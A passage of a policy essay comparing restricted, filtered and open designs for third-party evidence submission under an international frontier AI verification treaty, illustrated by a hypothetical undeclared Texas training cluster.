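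Griselda López of El Salvador, one of the two co-chairs, told reporters that many states had been eager to "finally have a say", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The other co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, recalled the UN secretary-general's remark that more than 100 countries had until recently had no part in AI affairs. The European Union's statement to the meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called broad participation an "essential precondition" for relevant results. In *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted a UN envoy as saying that AI was too consequential to be shaped by a few, though China would be one of those few under a bilateral treaty.

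Groups that want to take part in international talks on AI do not necessarily want to inspect data centres. The organisers of the UN Global Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (the skills and equipment to use and govern AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis of the statements at the meeting, found that universal access to AI was a recurring theme. The statements contained very little about where governments might deal with AI as a threat to peace or security.

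Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), who write on technology policy in Asia, made a more specific request in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*. They called for a formal way to bring outside evidence into the dialogue's deliberations, and for regular progress reports. They warned that without such structures the meeting might be well attended and then ignored. The survey of 300 organisations suggests that this would also disappoint participants, whose opinions depended on how much influence they had. The dialogue cannot bind anyone, and its main product so far is the co-chairs' summary.

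The scientific panel's 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Reviewers chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, and the European Union insists that the panel work free of outside pressure. A report on a suspected violation might persuade more governments if it came from such a panel rather than from the suspect's main rival. But the panel has no right to enter data centres or read company logs, and in February 2026 the United States, joined only by Paraguay, voted against appointing its members.

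If most governments mainly want access to AI, a right to complain about the United States or China may not win them over. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combined inspections with promised help on peaceful nuclear technology, which gave countries without nuclear weapons a practical reason to accept it. The draft superintelligence agreement would instead limit access by restricting chip sales, and countries that stayed out would have little reason to see the inspectors as more than agents of the United States and China.

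## Which set of rights would suit a frontier AI agreement?

Countries outside the agreement need at least some way to send evidence to the inspectors if they are to see the inspectors as more than agents of Washington and Beijing. It is easier to judge whether those countries should get more than that, and what companies, experts and insiders should get, by looking at complete designs than by looking at one right at a time.

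Restricted, filtered and open participation can each be developed into a set of rights for a frontier AI agreement. Restricted participation gives rights only to the parties to the agreement. Filtered participation lets third parties submit evidence and receive an acknowledgement, gives anyone accused a hearing, and allows experts accredited by the verification body to ask it to reconsider a refusal. Open participation requires the body to review every credible complaint.

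| | Restricted | Filtered | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-party state | None; it can pass evidence to a party | Submit and get a reply; a hearing if accused | Trigger a review; a hearing if accused |
| Firm | None; its government speaks for it | Submit and get a reply; a hearing if accused | Trigger a review; a hearing if accused |
| Independent expert | None, unless a party hires them | Submit and get a reply; ask for reconsideration if accredited | Trigger a review |
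| Insider | None; they can report to a party | Submit anonymously and get a reply; protection from retaliation | Trigger a review anonymously; protection from retaliation |

None of these rights would achieve much if the suspected country could veto the inspection, as the United States and China could under the draft superintelligence agreement. *Article X* in another version of that draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority of the council. That would help on a council of five, but a majority of two is both members. To keep the comparison fair, this section assumes that all three designs use the chemical weapons rule, under which neither country could block an inspection of itself.

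### Secrets and speed

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the defence magazine *War on the Rocks*, treats the episode as a warning for AI. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and each extra inspection was also a chance to spy.

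Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects this kind of dispute to escalate in an AI agreement. To show that a training run stayed under a limit, a company might have to reveal how many chips it has, how it connects them and how busy they are. A rival government could learn from the same data how fast the country can mobilise its computers and where the bottlenecks are. The inspected government fears this and hands over less. The other side is then less sure that the inspected country is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more access, which makes the inspected government more fearful still. Better AI worsens the problem, because a future system may extract secrets from data that looks harmless today.

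This argument counts against some participation rights much more than others. The right to submit evidence gives inspectors more information to work with. Malaysia, for example, could submit its own customs records, which can reassure inspectors about an American company without giving them access to the company. Rights to see documents, comment on draft findings or attend a hearing disclose information to more people, any of whom could leak it. Submitting evidence can disclose information too, since a full set of shipping records would show a good deal about a country's computing capacity.

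Software might reduce the leaks. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how several organisations could inspect code together and then run it on their private data. In principle, such code could compare Malaysia's shipping list with the American declaration and report only the chips missing from the declaration. Daley also wants the inspected side to be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, but considers it unproven that such safeguards would work against a hostile state.

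Speed is the other constraint. A system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning". The required speed depends on the training limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which cap training at between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. A cluster of 29,000 H100s would take one day to reach the lowest cap, ten days to reach 10^25 and about two years and nine months to reach the highest. For that cluster, a two-month procedure would be fast enough under the highest cap, but under a cap of 10^25 or lower, the developer would reach the limit before the inspectors finished.

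Companies also hold much of the expertise. An inspector needs experience with large training runs to tell from logs whether chips were training a model or answering customers' questions, and most people with that experience work for a few developers. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, where they would use the companies' existing monitoring systems and perhaps the companies' own AI agents to search the files. Even if an agreement gave companies no formal role, its inspectors would still depend on them. A competitor's engineers might be best able to recognise a false log, but they might also have the most to gain from claiming to have found one.

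### An undeclared data centre in Texas

Suppose that forty countries, including the United States and China, have accepted a limit of 10^26 operations, and an American developer is secretly using 29,000 H100s in Texas to exceed it. The developer needs a hundred days to reach the limit and started thirty days ago, so inspectors have seventy days to stop it.

Three outsiders have evidence. Malaysia, which has not joined the agreement, has customs records showing that about 3,600 servers assembled there went to a Texan company that does not appear in the American declaration. An analyst in Berlin has satellite pictures of a new building with rows of cooling units. A competing American developer has logs showing that someone at the building's internet addresses has sent its model millions of questions, perhaps to collect answers for training.

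Each item could have an innocent explanation. The servers might be in storage, the building might be a cryptocurrency mine, and the questions might come from a cloud company's ordinary customers. The three together would be much harder to explain, but someone would have to see all three to recognize this.

Under the restricted design, perhaps nobody would combine the evidence. Malaysia could give its records to China if it was willing to anger the United States. The competitor would be very unlikely to send its customers' data to China, so it would go to the US government, whose own compliance was in question. The analyst might look for a sympathetic European party or simply publish the pictures, which would alert the developer. If China combined the customs records with the published pictures, checked the site with its own satellites and demanded an inspection, a team might get inside two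 weeks after Malaysia first wrote, with 56 days to spare. But the developer could finish the run if China saved the matter for its next trade negotiation.

The verification body would leak little, because it would know only what China chose to tell it. But China would have learned something about Malaysia's trade, and Malaysia might learn the result from a newspaper. Many Americans would distrust an accusation from China, although the inspectors' photographs of 3,600 undeclared servers might persuade some.

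Under the filtered design, all three files would go to the same office. Its staff might acknowledge them within two days, notice that they concerned one site and order a new satellite picture. Under the corroboration rules proposed earlier, the competitor's logs could not justify a visit alone, but the customs records and the pictures come from separate sources and could corroborate them. The head of the body could call for an inspection on the eighth day and have a team inside by the tenth. *Article X* lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours before a team enters. These searches would make it harder to carry the model out on a drive, but not to send it over a network.

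Once inside, the inspectors would have to determine what the chips had been used for. The *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement, suggests auditing the chips' activity logs and rerunning a fraction of the work on hardware that both sides trust. The developer would receive the reasons for the visit when the team arrived, and a hearing before the body reached a conclusion. Meanwhile, the chips would stay switched off. Malaysia, the analyst and the competitor would each receive a brief notice of the result.

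This assumes that the official who opened the files took them seriously. They might be tired and decide that the building was a cryptocurrency mine, or be afraid of offending a major funder. An accredited analyst could ask a different team to review the files again, which might take another ten days, with fifty left. Malaysia could not ask for this itself and would have to find an accredited expert to take up its records. A drafter could reasonably give non-party states the same right, since there are fewer than 200 states and their requests would be unlikely to overwhelm the office.

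Under the open design, any of the three could force a review alone, and no official could dismiss the building as a mine without checking. In a quiet year, inspectors might arrive as quickly as under the filtered design. But if someone sent the flood of AI-written reports described earlier, about a thousand leads a year would pass screening, and ten people spending three days on each could check only about 730. After a year of this, a new complaint would wait about 140 days, twice the time left in the run.

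The body could review urgent complaints first. It would then be choosing what to pursue now, much as under the filtered design, but it would still have to review the others eventually.

Openness would also be harder to combine with secrecy. To prove that it had reviewed a complaint, the body would have to give fairly detailed reasons, which might describe a company's chips or a military customer. Even publishing a location has risks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. Malaysia would probably trust this result most, because no official could have suppressed its complaint, while the accused developer might trust it least, suspecting that its competitor had used the inspectors to study its building.

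### Two powers or forty countries

The inspections that AI Frontiers proposes offer the strongest case for excluding outsiders. Each country's inspectors could walk around the other's AI companies and read, but not change, their messages, code and logs. The two governments could supply the inspectors themselves, so they would need no large international staff, and nobody would have to sort through public complaints. The article argues that if Russian and American inspectors could count warheads at each other's bases, inspectors could use existing methods to check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen.

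The article is less convincing on secrecy. It argues that the companies would lose little, because spies can already steal their secrets. Anthropic evidently disagrees, since it removed most of METR's best evidence from a report it had invited METR to write. Inspectors at known companies also might not notice a secret building in Texas. AI Frontiers proposes finding one by making the leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records, and comparing these with the declared chips. One of those producers, TSMC, is in Taiwan, so even this two-country plan needs evidence from outside the two countries.

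The United States and China deeply mistrust each other. Broadband Breakfast's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes David Sacks, one of Trump's main advisers on AI, as saying that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". This mistrust favours the restricted design because neither government would want outsiders near its secrets, and each would be eager to catch the other cheating, which would leave outsiders with less to add. If relations improved, the case for letting only the two governments complain would weaken, since friendly governments may overlook each other's violations.

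In an agreement with forty parties, by contrast, most would have no spy satellites of their own, and many would depend on the United States or China for trade or defence. Accepting reports from anyone in the world would partly replace an intelligence service for them. The main argument for the filtered design is that it collects nearly all of this evidence without promising to investigate it all, so a few dozen analysts might be enough. The body running it also needs a head whom the great powers cannot easily dismiss. Without one, as under the draft superintelligence agreement, reports might pile up because nobody dared to open them.

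The best reason to choose the open design is to keep such a body from suppressing complaints. As the comparison with Aarhus suggested, the open design would work much better for a complaint that a party had never passed its whistleblower law than for a report of a hidden cluster. It also needs plenty of staff.

An agreement can therefore use different designs for different kinds of complaint. It could oblige the body to review any credible complaint about a party's laws, but let it choose which reports of hidden data centres to pursue. A complaint about a missing statute would then, awkwardly, have a stronger claim to attention than one about a forbidden training run. But the body would have every reason to investigate a promising lead on a training run anyway, and would be more tempted to put off a tedious dispute about legislation.

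### Opening in stages

Some of these rights could also begin later than others. Only parties would use the system at first, and outsiders would gain rights as the body hired staff and showed that it could keep secrets.

One reason to wait is that the technology is unfinished. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that would need special verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre for privacy-preserving checks. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, finds that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a review by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying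 on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. Until then, inspectors would need more intrusive access, and governments would worry more about who else might see the results.

Hidden chips, however, are a reason to hear from outsiders immediately. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors could track every new chip from the factory into a monitored building, they would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. Customs records would then be recent, and electricians who had worked on a hidden site would still remember it. Five years later, many of the chips would be obsolete, and a developer might already have used them. A body closed to outsiders for its first five years would miss their evidence when it was most useful.

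Better monitoring technology would not fill this gap. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking what data centres compute, excludes sites unknown to the inspectors, though it calls them a very important problem.

It would make more sense to delay only the rights that create a lot of work or expose secrets. From the first day, anyone could submit evidence and have it acknowledged. In the second year, once the body had decided enough cases for them to challenge, accredited experts might gain the right to ask it to reconsider a decision. The right to force a review of a party's laws could follow in the third year.

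One objection is that closed bodies seldom open, because the governments that would have to admit outsiders are the ones outsiders would accuse. Nobody seems to have counted how often closed bodies open, and the precedents are mixed. The UN human rights committees eventually opened to campaign groups. But the climate committee under the Paris Agreement is more closed than its predecessor under the Kyoto Protocol, and the public's right to complain under the Aarhus Convention may yet shrink.

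The treaty could expand third-party rights by default, with each new right taking effect on a fixed date unless three-quarters of the parties voted to postpone it for a year. A fixed date is safer than a condition such as "when the body has fifty analysts", which a government could block by paying its contribution late. But if the date came before the body had hired enough analysts, accredited experts would be asking an overworked office to repeat its work. The United States or China might also refuse to sign a treaty that expanded these rights automatically. Dropping the later rights would be a smaller loss than dropping the right to submit reports, because a right of appeal could still be added in the body's tenth year, while any reports engineers would have sent in the meantime would be lost.

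Governments could test some of this before they reach an agreement. Daley says an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later wrote into the nuclear test-ban treaty, and argues that AI needs much shorter cycles. A trial of outside evidence might take a few months. The organisers could mix genuine customs records and satellite pictures of a few known data centres with several thousand invented reports, then give them to a small team that did not know which were which. They would measure how long the team took to find the real sites and how much it learned about other parties' affairs in the process.
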